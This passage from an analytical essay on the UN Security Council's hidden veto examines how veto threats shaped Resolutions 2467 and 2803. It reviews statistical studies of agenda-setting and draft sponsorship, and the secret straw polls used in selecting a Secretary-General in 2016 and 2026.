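The record is much fuller for Resolution 2467, on sexual violence in conflict. Germany, then an elected member, wrote the draft and planned to have the Council adopt it at a high-level debate on 23 April 2019, during its month as president. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) traces the passage on health care for survivors through four versions:

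| Version | What it contained on health care |
|---|---|
| First German draft | Concern at the lack of funds for sexual and reproductive health care, including emergency contraception and safe abortion |
| Second version | A paragraph from Resolution 2106 of 2013, urging the UN and donors to provide health services, "including sexual and reproductive health" |
| Draft in blue | Health services "in line with Resolution 2106", with no list of what they include |
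| Adopted text | No paragraph on the subject, only a mention of Resolution 2106 in the preamble |

Security Council Report attributes the removal of references to "sexual health" from the UN resolution on sexual violence to the threat of an American veto. The Japan Times (2019), citing diplomats, reported that the Trump administration objected to the phrase because it regarded it as code for abortion. In *US successfully removes 'sexual health' references from UN resolution on sexual violence*, CNN reported seeing a draft on which a German delegate had marked possible changes to meet American concerns. Researchers rarely get evidence that ties wording to an objection so directly.

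In the second version, Germany retreated to wording the Council had adopted six years earlier, and the United States still refused it. A change in one permanent member's policy was enough to make established language unacceptable.

The cut did not attract other votes either. After the resolution passed, Belgium, France, South Africa and the United Kingdom all said they regretted the omission. France and the United Kingdom could have threatened vetoes to keep the paragraph, but the threat would hardly have been believable because, unlike the United States, which appeared willing to go without a resolution, they preferred a weaker one to none.

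Other changes are harder to attribute to one country, because China, Russia and the United States all threatened vetoes at some stage. On 20 April, China and Russia circulated a rival text that removed every reference to the ICC and to sexual violence "in post-conflict situations", as well as new tasks for the Council's informal expert group on women, peace and security. Germany dropped the expert group's new tasks, but Russia still put the rival text in blue the night before the debate, apparently to extract more concessions.

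During the debate itself, Germany changed the draft to recognise the expert group's work instead of welcoming it, and removed a reference to sexual violence in counter-terrorism sanctions. The final vote was 13 in favour and none against, with China and Russia abstaining. Russia said afterwards that it could abstain only because "wholly unacceptable" provisions had been removed.

The wording on the ICC could reflect pressure from the United States or from China and Russia. Germany removed praise for the court's work after the United States objected, but China and Russia wanted all mention of the court removed. The adopted text still acknowledged, in neutral terms, that the Rome Statute covers sexual crimes, so possibly none of the three got everything it wanted.

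Germany's proposal for a Council working group on sexual violence was also removed from the draft. China and Russia opposed it, but several members worried about its budget and whether it would duplicate existing work, so it might have failed even if nobody had a veto.

Removing the paragraph did not withdraw the Council's earlier request for reproductive health services, because Resolution 2106 remains in force. A commentary published by the London School of Economics nevertheless called the episode a dangerous precedent because a veto threat had held the text hostage. Christoph Heusgen, Germany's ambassador, asked whether his country should have stopped work and waited for "better weather" because one government objected. The adopted resolution did contain other gains, including a new report on children born of sexual violence and support for organisations led by survivors.

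### Resolution 2803: when a permanent member holds the pen

In the previous three cases, France, the United Kingdom or Germany wrote the text. In November 2025 the United States wrote a draft to carry out President Donald Trump's plan for Gaza after the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. The draft welcomed a "Board of Peace", chaired by Trump, that would oversee Gaza's government during a transition. It also authorised an international stabilisation force that would not be a UN operation.

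The early American text leaked, so a direct comparison is possible. These are the main provisions of *Draft UNSCR* (2025) and of the adopted text, UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025):

| Subject | Leaked early draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Board's role | When the Palestinian Authority has completed reforms to the Board's satisfaction | When the Authority has completed reforms outlined in named proposals and can take back control securely |
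| Palestinian statehood | No mention | A "credible pathway" may open after reform and rebuilding |
| Israeli withdrawal | No mention | Tied to milestones for demilitarisation, with Israel keeping a security perimeter |
| Aid organisations found to have misused aid | Ineligible for further assistance | No such rule |
| Reports to the Council | None | A written report from the Board every six months |
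| Stabilisation force | May use "all necessary measures", under the Board's strategic guidance | Unchanged |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 | Unchanged |

The added sentences on statehood and Israeli withdrawal were less of a concession than they appear, because they came almost word for word from Trump's plan, which the first draft already endorsed. The United States lost more when the clause on aid was removed. Members saw that clause as aimed at UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2025).

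China and Russia had wanted far more removed. Four diplomats told Amiri (2025), in *Gaza stabilization force proposal by U.S. gets pushback*, that the two countries had asked for the Board of Peace to be taken out of the text. One said they wanted to cut more than half the draft and keep only a stabilisation force that reported to the Council.

On 13 November Russia circulated its own text, *Zero draft* (2025), which left out the Board and asked the Secretary-General for options on how to deploy a force. It also affirmed a two-state solution, with Gaza and the West Bank united under the Palestinian Authority. The adopted resolution included none of these provisions. On statehood, it kept the weaker wording that the United States had already added.

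The order of events shows that Algeria's objections moved the United States. On 10 November, the United States put a revised draft under silence procedure, with the new reporting duty and without the clause on aid. Algeria, China and Russia broke silence. The United States then added the language on statehood, and this time only China and Russia broke silence. The United States made no further changes and put the text in blue.

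When China and Russia were the only veto holders and the only members still formally objecting, they got nothing more. The United States may have most needed to satisfy Algeria, because Algeria was negotiating for the Arab Group. Algeria told the Council that some of its proposals had gone into the text, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Pakistan, another elected member, took credit for the reporting duty and for a call to maintain the ceasefire. It would therefore be a mistake to credit those changes to Chinese or Russian pressure, even though both countries had demanded more oversight.

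The resolution passed on 17 November with 13 votes in favour and none against. China and Russia abstained, both citing the position of the Palestinians and of countries in the region, and Russia never put its own draft to a vote. Three days earlier, Egypt, Indonesia, Jordan, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had joined the United States in calling for swift adoption. Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803, and what does it mean* (2025) argues that regional support allowed hesitant Council members to vote for the text despite their misgivings. A veto would have set Russia and China against governments whose support they usually seek.

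Neither country seems to have announced a veto. On 13 November diplomats were unsure whether either would veto, but the next day a diplomat quoted in ClickOrlando's *US presses for approval of UN resolution on Gaza* (2025) expected both to abstain. Any threat was at most implicit, and the United States went ahead with a vote anyway.

Diplomats also told Amiri that the Americans might go ahead with willing countries if the Council refused. In Voeten's model, this would be an outside option, but its value is doubtful. Chatham House reports that many of the countries asked to contribute troops insisted on a UN mandate, and concludes that the plan could not have gone ahead without the resolution. Regional backing probably mattered more than any American threat to act alone.

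Drafting the resolution gave the United States a further advantage. Several members that voted yes, including Guyana and Somalia, wanted an explicit commitment to a two-state solution. They could not add one without US consent, because the United States could have vetoed any amendment. The phrase appears in neither the leaked draft nor the resolution, so a list of deletions would not include it.

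### Ordinary compromise or a concession under threat

Defenders of the permanent members could reply that this is normal diplomacy. Every negotiated text loses some of its first wording, and members without a veto also win changes, as Algeria and Pakistan did. Amiri describes part of the bargaining over Gaza as typical negotiation. On this view, the changes between drafts show only that fifteen governments had to agree.

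A deletion proves little by itself. It is a concession under threat only if the sponsor changed the wording because it expected a permanent member to vote no, and would otherwise have kept it. The test is to imagine the same objection coming from an elected member. If the sponsor could have passed its preferred text despite that member's negative vote, but gave way to a permanent member, the veto probably made the difference.

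Resolution 2467 passes this test most clearly. If an elected member had made the American demand, Germany could have let that member vote no, as long as nine others voted yes. Germany might still have made some concession to keep a close ally's support. But it had already rewritten the paragraph twice, and removing it disappointed at least four members whose votes Germany also wanted.

The veto also shaped Resolution 1593, since the referral had wide support and an American vote against it would have mattered only as a veto. It is doubtful whether the veto shaped Resolution 1539, because the Secretariat changed a report that it controlled and Britain had a case on the merits. Most of the changes to Resolution 2803 look like ordinary bargaining. The United States made them while elected members were also asking for them, and stopped making changes when only China and Russia were holding out.

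The American threat over Resolution 2467 may have been a bluff. To veto the German text, the United States would have had to vote against a resolution on wartime rape in front of two Nobel Peace Prize laureates, Denis Mukwege and Nadia Murad, who were briefing the Council that day. It might have abstained instead, but Germany gave way, so the threat was never tested.

### What the comparison misses

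Comparing drafts depends on leaks, and the earliest leaked version may not be the first. When the American draft on Gaza became public, two US officials told the Associated Press (2025) that it was an early template and that discussions were already changing it. The comparison would not show anything that Israel, Egypt or Qatar had removed before then. Drafts on contentious subjects are probably also more likely to leak, which would make the leaked drafts a poor sample of Council business.

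Many demands are never written down. A diplomat can ask for a deletion in a corridor or by phone, and the next draft will show what was removed but not why. The last changes to Resolution 2467 came from bilateral exchanges during the debate. Outsiders know who wanted them largely because participants spoke about them afterwards and Russia explained its vote.

A first draft can also exaggerate what its sponsor wanted, because a sponsor that expects cuts may include demands it is willing to give up. Some members privately questioned why Germany had put so many contested subjects into one text. If Germany included a few of them to trade away, a list of deletions would overstate what it lost.

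The most serious gap in a comparison of drafts is wording that a sponsor leaves out from the start because it expects a veto. Security Council Report quotes Louise Allen and Laura Shepherd, two specialists on women and armed conflict, who suggested that the "smart play" in 2019 might have been to put the subject into "maintenance mode" while the Trump administration was in office. If Germany had done that, it would never have written the paragraph on reproductive health, and comparing drafts could not have shown that the paragraph was missing.

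## Statistical studies of missing action, sponsors and votes

Archives and leaked drafts only cover subjects that somebody wrote about. Statistical studies can also cover those that left no written record, if researchers list occasions when the Council might have acted, such as every civil war since 1990, and check which ones it ignored.

### Why voting records are not enough

Council members seldom call a vote unless they expect the draft to pass. Marbach (2021), in *Analyzing decision records from committees*, therefore treats the Council's recorded votes as a selected sample. A selection problem arises when what researchers want to study has already influenced which cases they can see.

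Suppose sponsors consider ten drafts and drop the four that permanent members would veto. The record then contains six drafts, all adopted. If the permanent members become more obstructive and would veto seven, the sponsors drop those seven and the record contains three drafts, all adopted, so the success rate is 100 per cent in both cases.

Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2018), in *Sponsoring Resolutions on Civil Wars in the UN Security Council*, examined 1,175 conflict-years from 1989 to 2014. A conflict-year is one conflict in one calendar year, and the data include the three years after the fighting ended. No Council member sponsored a peacekeeping resolution in 1,097 of these conflict-years, or 93 per cent.

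Permanent members vetoed five peacekeeping drafts in that period, two on Cyprus and one each on Guatemala, Macedonia and Georgia. But none of those votes took place during a conflict in the sample or in the three years after one. An analyst who used only votes would therefore find no vetoes in any of the 1,175 conflict-years.

More voting data would not show how veto threats affect drafts before a vote. *Introducing the UNSCRA dataset* (Knapp, 2025) has information on the sponsors of 2,179 drafts tabled between 1990 and 2023. *Dynamics of Co-Sponsorship across Member Categories in the United Nations Security Council* (Helou and Hosli, 2026) summarizes Knapp's findings that almost all drafts from France, the United Kingdom and the United States pass once they reach a vote, while drafts co-sponsored by China or Russia are less likely to. France, the United Kingdom and the United States can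 rewrite or abandon a draft that would fail, as the sponsors of the Kosovo draft did in 2007, so their high pass rate does not mean that they meet little resistance.

### Which conflicts get attention

Several researchers have studied the earlier question of which conflicts the UN deals with at all. In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter*, Beardsley and Schmidt (2012) used more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002 to test whether the UN does most where the danger to peace is greatest or serves the private interests of the five permanent members. The severity of a crisis and its potential to escalate predicted UN involvement significantly better than the permanent members' interests did.

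Frederking and Patane (2017), in *Legitimacy and the UN Security Council Agenda*, came to a similar conclusion about the Council itself after counting its meetings and resolutions on 40 conflicts from 1991 to 2013. Conflicts with more deaths and more refugees were significantly more likely to be on the agenda. Permanent members' trade with the warring parties and arms sales to them made no significant difference.

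*Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that permanent members' interests matter. Binder and Golub measured how long civil conflicts after the Cold War took to reach the Council's agenda. Libya got there six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict, while the conflict in Uganda took more than ten years. Their data cover 276 episodes of fighting in 145 conflicts, each with at least 25 deaths a year. Just under 30 per cent of the episodes reached the agenda.

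Binder and Golub estimated what raises or lowers the "hazard rate", which is the chance that a conflict not yet on the agenda will reach it at a given moment. This table gives their main estimates for ties between Council members and the country at war:

| Tie to the country at war | Effect when permanent members have it | Effect when elected members have it |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | One ally: 63% lower, but only after about six months. Several allies: about 70% lower | One or two allies: no clear effect. Four or more: 214% higher |
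| Shared border | 80% lower | 40% lower |
| Arms supplies | 89% lower | No clear effect |
| Trade | 78% lower after a month, 94% after a year | 89% lower after a month, 95% after three months |

The arms and trade figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies between cases.

These effects are large. A conflict with a 10 per cent chance of reaching the agenda each month would have a 72 per cent chance of getting there within a year. If the same conflict bordered a permanent member, its monthly chance would fall to 2 per cent and its chance over a year to about 22 per cent.

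Need also mattered. An additional 212 civilian deaths in a year, again one standard deviation, raised the hazard rate by about 67 per cent. Refugees had a smaller effect that took some weeks to appear. Total battle deaths made no clear difference, which suggests that members respond more to the killing of civilians than to the scale of the fighting.

### Why the findings differ

The three studies measure different things. Beardsley and Schmidt used a seven-point scale of UN involvement and looked only at crises between states, as Binder (2015) points out in *Paths to intervention*. Their period includes the whole Cold War. They counted permanent members' interests only where these were unrelated to the UN's mission or at odds with it, so a permanent member that wanted to end a dangerous war on its border would not count as self-interested. Even so, Binder and Golub cite the study as further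 evidence that permanent members try to keep the UN out of their spheres of influence.

Binder and Golub's disagreement with Frederking and Patane is harder to explain, because both studies cover the post-Cold War Council and measure arms transfers and trade. Frederking and Patane left out conflicts that never killed 1,000 people in a single year, but this does not seem to explain the disagreement. When Binder and Golub dropped the smaller conflicts from their own data, most of their results stayed the same or grew stronger.

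The most likely reason is that one study counts meetings and the other measures the wait before the first one. In a hypothetical set of twenty equally deadly wars, ten are in countries allied with a permanent member. Two of those ten reach the agenda, along with eight of the other ten, and the Council then holds twelve meetings a year on each. Among the wars on the agenda, an alliance makes no difference to the number of meetings, although it greatly affected which wars got there. Allies' wars would show fewer meetings on average if a researcher included the ten wars that never reached the agenda and counted them as having none, so the choice of cases matters as much as the choice of measure.

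Permanent members may want to keep the Council away from an ally, but they may also want the UN to share the burden of a war they are already involved in. Yukari Iwanami's study of civil wars from 1946 to 1999, as described by Binder and Golub, found that a war was less likely to reach the agenda if it involved a permanent member's ally or took place in its former colony, but more likely if a permanent member had already intervened. A study that combined these interests could find no effect because the opposing effects cancelled out.

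Need and interest may also work together. In a 2015 article, Binder compares 31 humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004 and finds two routes to coercive action by the Council. Both required great suffering and substantial earlier involvement by international institutions. One also required the crisis to spill over into neighbouring countries, and the other required the target state to be weak. Binder notes that an alliance with a permanent member can help a state resist intervention, so severe suffering may lead to action mainly where nobody powerful is protecting the government concerned.

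Explaining the Council's actions by the permanent members' interests can also be circular. The Council can do nothing unless those members at least acquiesce, so anything it does can be said to suit their interests. Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman, two scholars of peacekeeping whom Binder quotes, warn that this argument "often approaches tautology". Researchers can test it only if they measure the interests separately, before looking at what the Council did. They can do so using alliances, borders and trade, but these are crude measures of what a government wants.

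### Is it the veto that delays a conflict?

Binder and Golub's results fit the idea of a hidden veto, but permanent members have no veto over the agenda. China and Russia voted against discussing Zimbabwe in July 2005 and Myanmar in September 2006, and the Council discussed both anyway.

The veto could still cause the delay indirectly. A member that expects a permanent member to block any later resolution has less reason to ask for a meeting. The vetoes of draft resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008 show why it might hesitate.

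However, elected members' ties can also delay a conflict from reaching the agenda, even though these members have no veto. The estimated effect of their trade is about as large as that of the permanent members' trade. Binder and Golub give the example of India, which has tried to keep the conflicts in Kashmir and Sri Lanka off the agenda. If states without a veto can do this, some of the permanent members' success must come from ordinary lobbying.

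Data on alliances are better evidence that the veto matters. A country with several allies among the elected members reaches the agenda faster, while one with several allies among the permanent members waits longer. The veto could explain the difference, but so could the permanent members' greater wealth and military power, or a stronger wish to handle their allies' wars themselves.

Divisions among its members also slowed the Council down. Binder and Golub used votes in the General Assembly to estimate how far apart members were. Wider divisions among the permanent members reduced the hazard rate mainly in the first weeks of a conflict, while those among the elected members reduced it by about 35 per cent, an effect that lasted in most of the models. One would expect this pattern if the main difficulty at this stage is finding nine votes.

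### Subjects that reach the agenda and stall

The Council does not act on every item on its agenda. Allen and Yuen collected daily data on every agenda item from 1994 to 2013 so that researchers could distinguish the items the Council acted on from those that remained for years without action. For each item, they recorded public meetings, private consultations, resolutions, presidential statements and vetoes.

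The private consultations are the most useful part of the data for studying hidden vetoes. If members met repeatedly on a subject but adopted nothing, someone may have been blocking a text. They may equally have been receiving briefings, with no draft to discuss. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from these data, which include only the number of consultations.

Other collections leave these talks out. The *Collective Security Dataset 1990-2020* contains 6,123 formal Council meetings and codes what members discussed and decided at each. It includes private meetings, for which no minutes are available, only because they have an official number.

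Allen and Yuen started from the Council's annual list of matters before it, so their data omit any subject that never made the list. In a separate 2017 paper, described by Binder and Golub, Allen and Yuen suspected that permanent members keep the issues closest to their own interests off the agenda. If they are right, the Council's most heavily obstructed subjects are not among the items that stalled after 1994.

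### Treating a missing vote as a refusal

Marbach proposes studying votes that never took place by assuming that, in each year of each conflict, all fifteen Council members privately decide whether to support a UN peace operation. If the Council sends one, enough members must have supported it. If it does not, Marbach counts this as a rejection, either because a permanent member objected or because fewer than nine members were in favour. Statisticians call this partial observability, because researchers can see the Council's decision but not the individual choices behind it.

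Each member's probability of supporting an operation depends on measurable factors, such as its trade with the country at war. Fifteen members with two choices each can produce 32,768 patterns of votes, of which only 848 satisfy the voting rule, with all five permanent members and at least four elected members in favour. The method adds up the probabilities of these 848 patterns for each year in which the Council sent an operation, and of the other 31,920, which all amount to a rejection, for each year in which it did not. It then estimates how trade and other factors would have to affect members' choices to make the actual record likely.

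Suppose each of the five permanent members independently acquiesces in a proposal with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all five do so is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. A rule requiring all five to acquiesce would therefore block 41 per cent of proposals, even though each member objects to only one in ten.

Now suppose that each of the ten elected members supports a proposal with a probability of one half. Of 100 proposals, the expected results are:

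| What would happen in a vote | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Adopted | 49 |
| Nine or more votes in favour, but a permanent member votes no | 23 |
| Fewer than nine votes, and a permanent member votes no | 18 |
| Fewer than nine votes, with no permanent member against | 10 |

Only the 23 proposals in the second row would count as vetoes if the Council voted. If sponsors foresee the result and drop every proposal that would fail, an outsider sees only the 49 resolutions.

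A very different Council could produce the same record. If the permanent members never objected and each elected member supported a proposal with a probability of 0.35, about 49 of the 100 would again pass. All the failures would then be due to a lack of votes rather than a veto. Counting adopted resolutions is therefore not enough to distinguish the two Councils.

Marbach's method avoids this problem by assuming that a given factor affects every member's choice in the same way. The method can therefore estimate the effect of trade on members in general, but not on Russia or the United States in particular. Marbach also ran simpler models using one permanent member's trade at a time. The estimates for Russia and the United Kingdom were strongly negative, but Marbach warns against reading them as signs of Russian and British obstruction, because trade with one member is only a poor measure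 of trade with all fifteen.

### What Marbach found

Marbach applied the method to 885 conflict-years in 102 civil conflicts. The Council sent an operation to 17 of them. The estimates give a 95 per cent probability that more trade with the country at war makes a member less likely to support an operation.

In 2015, Szymon Stojek and Jaroslav Tir had found the opposite, that more trade with the permanent members made peacekeeping after a ceasefire more likely. Marbach attributes much of their result to conflicts that directly involved a permanent member, such as Northern Ireland. Marbach's own data exclude every conflict on a permanent member's territory, including those in Northern Ireland and Chechnya.

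To see how much the missing votes matter, Marbach tested the method on 85 abortion decisions by American state supreme courts, where the 605 votes by individual judges are public. An earlier study had found that judges chosen in nonpartisan elections were more likely to follow public opinion. When Marbach deleted the individual votes and kept only the courts' decisions, the method still gave a 90 per cent probability that this finding was true, though some other estimates became much less certain.

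The test is encouraging, but those judges voted on cases that were actually before them. In most of the Council's missing cases, nobody had proposed anything, yet the method still records a rejection by the Council. The host government may not have wanted peacekeepers, or a regional organisation may already have sent some.

The assumption that members choose independently is also doubtful. In the example above, it implies that all five permanent members acquiesce 59 per cent of the time. The figure would be 90 per cent if they always took the same position, and 50 per cent if their objections never coincided. China and Russia often act together, so the true figure is probably between these extremes and may vary by subject. Marbach shows that such links need not distort the estimated effect of trade if their causes are unrelated to trade.

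Marbach's model also simplifies voting by allowing members only to support or oppose a text. A permanent member that lets a text pass therefore counts as one of the nine votes it needs. In the Council, a permanent member can instead abstain, which avoids a veto but means the sponsor needs another vote. When China and Russia abstained on Resolution 1973 on Libya, for example, the text needed the votes of at least six elected members, rather than the four that Marbach's model would require, and got seven.

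Marbach also notes that the method suits choices between acting and not acting. If members always act and argue only about how much to do, the list of decisions contains little information. For example, a resolution that loses its sanctions to a veto threat would count as a success.

### When nobody sponsors a draft

Chiou and colleagues object that Marbach's method leaves out sponsorship. The Council cannot vote on a draft until at least one member sponsors it, so the easiest way for a member to make a mission less likely is not to sponsor a draft for it. Their model treats sponsorship as a volunteer's game, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone and each player would be content to let someone else volunteer.

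In their model, member j's gain from sponsoring a resolution in conflict-year i is:

Uᵢⱼ(R) × ∏ (1 − sᵢₕ)

R is the draft resolution, and Uᵢⱼ(R) is how much member j values having the Council consider it. The probability that another member, h, sponsors the draft is sᵢₕ. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the values of (1 − sᵢₕ) for all fourteen other members, which gives the probability that none of them sponsors it. Member j's sponsorship makes a difference only if no other member sponsors the draft.

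Suppose a draft is worth 10 units to a member. If each of the other fourteen members has a 5 per cent chance of sponsoring it, there is a 49 per cent chance that none will, and the member's expected gain from sponsoring it is 4.9 units. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the expected gain falls to about 0.4. A member can therefore strongly favour a draft and still leave others to sponsor it.

The model then converts the gain into a probability of sponsoring. In the basic version, a member with nothing to gain would sponsor half the time. Chiou and colleagues correct this by adding a term, τ, which can represent the drawbacks of sponsoring. Their estimate of τ, about 1.5, lowers that probability to 18 per cent.

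The results only partly support the idea that permanent members protect their own regions. Most members were more likely to sponsor resolutions on conflicts in former Russian colonies than elsewhere, although the United States was less likely to. China and France were less likely to sponsor resolutions on countries from which they imported a lot. Conflicts in Asia attracted far fewer sponsors than those in Africa. In simpler models that left out the interaction between members, violence against civilians made sponsorship more likely, and the effect was statistically significant for six of the fifteen seats.

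These estimates are fragile. Only 78 conflict-years had a sponsored resolution, and 53 of those involved "presidential" texts, which have no named sponsor and which Chiou and colleagues counted as sponsored by all fifteen members. Several effects change from one model to another. Chiou and colleagues describe the United Kingdom as significantly more likely to sponsor resolutions on its former colonies, but the estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two.

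The main difficulty in using the model to study hidden vetoes is the term Uᵢⱼ(R), because the equation has no separate term for the chance of a veto. A member that wants a mission but expects Russia to block it and a member that does not care about the conflict may both see little value in a draft, and the model treats them alike.

### Who sponsors drafts

Helou and Hosli studied the 875 drafts with named sponsors that came before the Council from 2009 to 2023, including those that failed. Their yearly counts show a large shift towards drafts sponsored by a single P3 member:

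| Drafts | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts with a sponsor | 42 | 45 | 60 | 61 |
| Sponsored by one P3 member alone | 15 | 5 | 39 | 33 |
| Sponsored or co-sponsored by an elected member | 23 | 37 | 13 | 19 |
| Sponsored by Russia alone | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

China never sponsored a draft alone in those fifteen years. Russia did so 21 times, and each draft failed because the United States vetoed it or it did not get nine votes. Evidently, expecting to lose does not always stop a sponsor from putting a draft to a vote.

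Helou and Hosli suggest that penholding helped to push elected members aside, and that the hidden veto probably explains why permanent members dominate. The timing fits penholding only loosely, because the P3 had already held most of the pens for years by 2013, when elected members sponsored or co-sponsored 82 per cent of drafts. Something else must have changed after 2013, and worsening relations among the permanent members are an obvious candidate.

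Sponsorship also doesn't reliably show who wrote or shaped a text, because a state can sponsor a draft to show support without helping to write it, or win major changes to a draft it doesn't sponsor. China's lack of solo drafts may reflect a fear of American vetoes, but it could equally reflect a preference for negotiating changes to other members' drafts.

### Three explanations for the same silence

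Nobody tables a draft on some wars, and the reasons can differ, but these wars all enter the data in the same way, with no sponsor, no vote and no resolution. In one war, several members might want a peacekeeping mission but expect China to veto it. In another, perhaps no member cares enough to propose one. In a third, the United Kingdom might want a mission that no permanent member would object to, but only seven members would vote for it.

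None of these studies can separate fear of a veto from lack of interest or lack of nine votes as the reason the Council did not act. Knowing that a country is a Chinese ally would help a little, because such countries tend to wait longer for the Council's attention. But the alliance might also discourage elected members that depend on Chinese trade, in which case the draft would also lack votes. One cause can also produce another, since a government may lose interest in a subject because it has learned that a permanent member will block action on it.

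The studies also mostly cover armed conflicts, for which researchers have reasonably complete lists. No similar list exists of the occasions when the Council might have acted on climate change or a new technology, so researchers cannot say what share of possible resolutions on these subjects never appeared.

Marbach suggests recovering some of the missing choices from archives or members' personal notes and adding them to the statistical model. Even a modest number could make it possible to estimate the behaviour of individual members. But the recovered choices would have to be representative, and the archives cover some conflicts and governments far better than others. Proposals to log veto threats as they happen are meant to collect better evidence from the start.

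## Attempts to record veto threats directly

The secret straw polls the Security Council holds when choosing a Secretary-General are its only procedure that shows likely vetoes before a vote. The General Assembly makes the appointment, but only on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto.

### How the straw polls work

Security Council Report (2026) traces the method to a deadlock in 1981. China kept vetoing Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who wanted a third term as Secretary-General, and the United States vetoed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. After 16 formal ballots without a result, the Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to step aside. Otunnu then gave the permanent members blue papers listing nine new candidates and asked which they would "discourage". He gave all fifteen members white papers to mark the candidates they would "encourage".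 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru proved broadly acceptable, and the Council recommended him that December.

Today each member receives a separate ballot for every candidate and marks "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". All ballots look alike in the early rounds, but the permanent members use red ones in later rounds. The count then shows how many permanent members oppose a candidate, but not which ones.

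The Council guards this anonymity closely. In 2016 members marked their ballots with identical pens and folded them three times, and the president shredded the papers after each round. In 2006 a single paper had listed all the candidates, so a member's pattern of marks could have revealed who had cast the ballot.

No Secretariat staff attend the straw polls on Secretary-General candidates, and the Council keeps no official record of the results. Denmark, Greece and Latvia wanted to publish the 2026 tallies, but several members, including some elected ones, objected, according to Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026). The Council president tells each nominating state its candidate's score and the highest and lowest scores in the field.

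The results leak anyway. In 2016 they came out so quickly that Council presidents found themselves refusing to discuss numbers that everyone already had.

### The selections of 2016 and 2026

António Guterres of Portugal led each of the first five polls in 2016, Devex reported at the time. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, published leaked figures for the first poll. Guterres received 12 "encourage" votes, no "discourage" votes and three of no opinion. Danilo Türk of Slovenia received 11 "encourage" votes, two "discourage" votes and two of no opinion.

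In the next four rounds, two or three members voted to discourage Guterres. Nobody outside the Council could tell from the tallies whether a permanent member was among them, because the ballots all looked the same. The sixth poll, on 5 October, was the only one with red ballots. Guterres received 13 "encourage" votes and no "discourage" votes. One permanent member and one elected member expressed no opinion. The Council recommended him the next day.

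The 2026 selection has gone much less smoothly. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the first poll, on 30 July, with ten "encourage" votes, according to leaked results in *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll* by 1 for 8 Billion, a civil society campaign for a more open selection. Just Security's *U.N. Secretary-General Candidates May Agree More than They Differ* noted that only one member discouraged her in that round.

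Red ballots first appeared in the sixth poll, on 16 October. Two diplomats said that Grynspan and the other two leading candidates, Rafael Grossi of Argentina and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana, each received two red "discourage" votes, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). At least one permanent member must therefore have turned against Grynspan since July.

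Grynspan had 12 "encourage" votes on 5 November but only 10 in the ninth poll, on 20 November. In that round, at least two permanent members reportedly opposed each of the eight candidates (Arete News, *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes*, 2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, urged candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, 2026).

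The tenth poll followed on 30 November. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for four of the candidates, from which the elected members' opposition follows by subtraction:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage, permanent members | Discourage, elected members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 1 | 4 |
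| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Of these four, only Grynspan had the nine votes needed for a recommendation. If members had voted the same way in a formal meeting, the permanent members' votes against her would have been vetoes. The other three would have failed without a veto, as the Palestinian draft did in 2014.

By 4 December the Council had still not recommended anyone, and Guterres was due to leave at the end of the month. Waltz said the Council might have to make "contingency plans". Several candidacies are stuck, at least partly because of opposition from permanent members, and none of this appears in the veto record.

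### How well a "discourage" ballot predicts a veto

The best test came in 1996, when Boutros Boutros-Ghali sought a second term. He received one negative vote, believed to be American, in the straw polls of 18 November. The Council held a formal vote the next day, and the United States vetoed the recommendation.

The same selection also produced the clearest counterexample. One permanent member, widely believed to be France, voted to discourage Kofi Annan of Ghana in six rounds of coloured ballots between 10 and 13 December. It then dropped its opposition, and the Council recommended Annan without a vote. According to Security Council Report, it is generally understood that France changed its position after being promised a senior UN post. If so, France was using its ballots to bargain, and the resolution does not record the concession it won.

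Opposition to a candidate can shift quickly. Between 20 and 30 November, the number of permanent members discouraging Nusseibeh fell from three to one, while the number of elected members doing so rose from three to four. These changes may reflect private deals, or members may have compared the remaining candidates again.

A coloured poll without opposition from any permanent member has been a more reliable guide. Such polls preceded the recommendations of Boutros-Ghali in 1991, Annan in 1996, Ban Ki-moon in 2006 and Guterres in 2016, and no permanent member vetoed any of them. Four cases are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a government that has just chosen not to oppose a candidate in a secret poll has little reason to veto that candidate soon afterwards.

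Nobody can calculate how often a "discourage" ballot would lead to a veto, because the Council rarely holds a formal vote on a candidate whom a permanent member opposes. Bluffing also carries little risk in a secret poll, as it does in the bargaining models. A red "discourage" ballot is therefore strong evidence that a permanent member opposes a candidate on the day of the poll, but weaker evidence of how it would finally vote.

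The Council could not easily use straw polls for draft resolutions. The polls are held on a fixed list of candidates, while a draft changes during negotiations, and a permanent member may object to one paragraph and accept the rest. Straw polls also miss people who never stand because they expect a permanent member to block them.

### The proposal for a register

Nahory, who thought hidden vetoes impossible to count, had no list of cases behind the estimate of "many hundreds".

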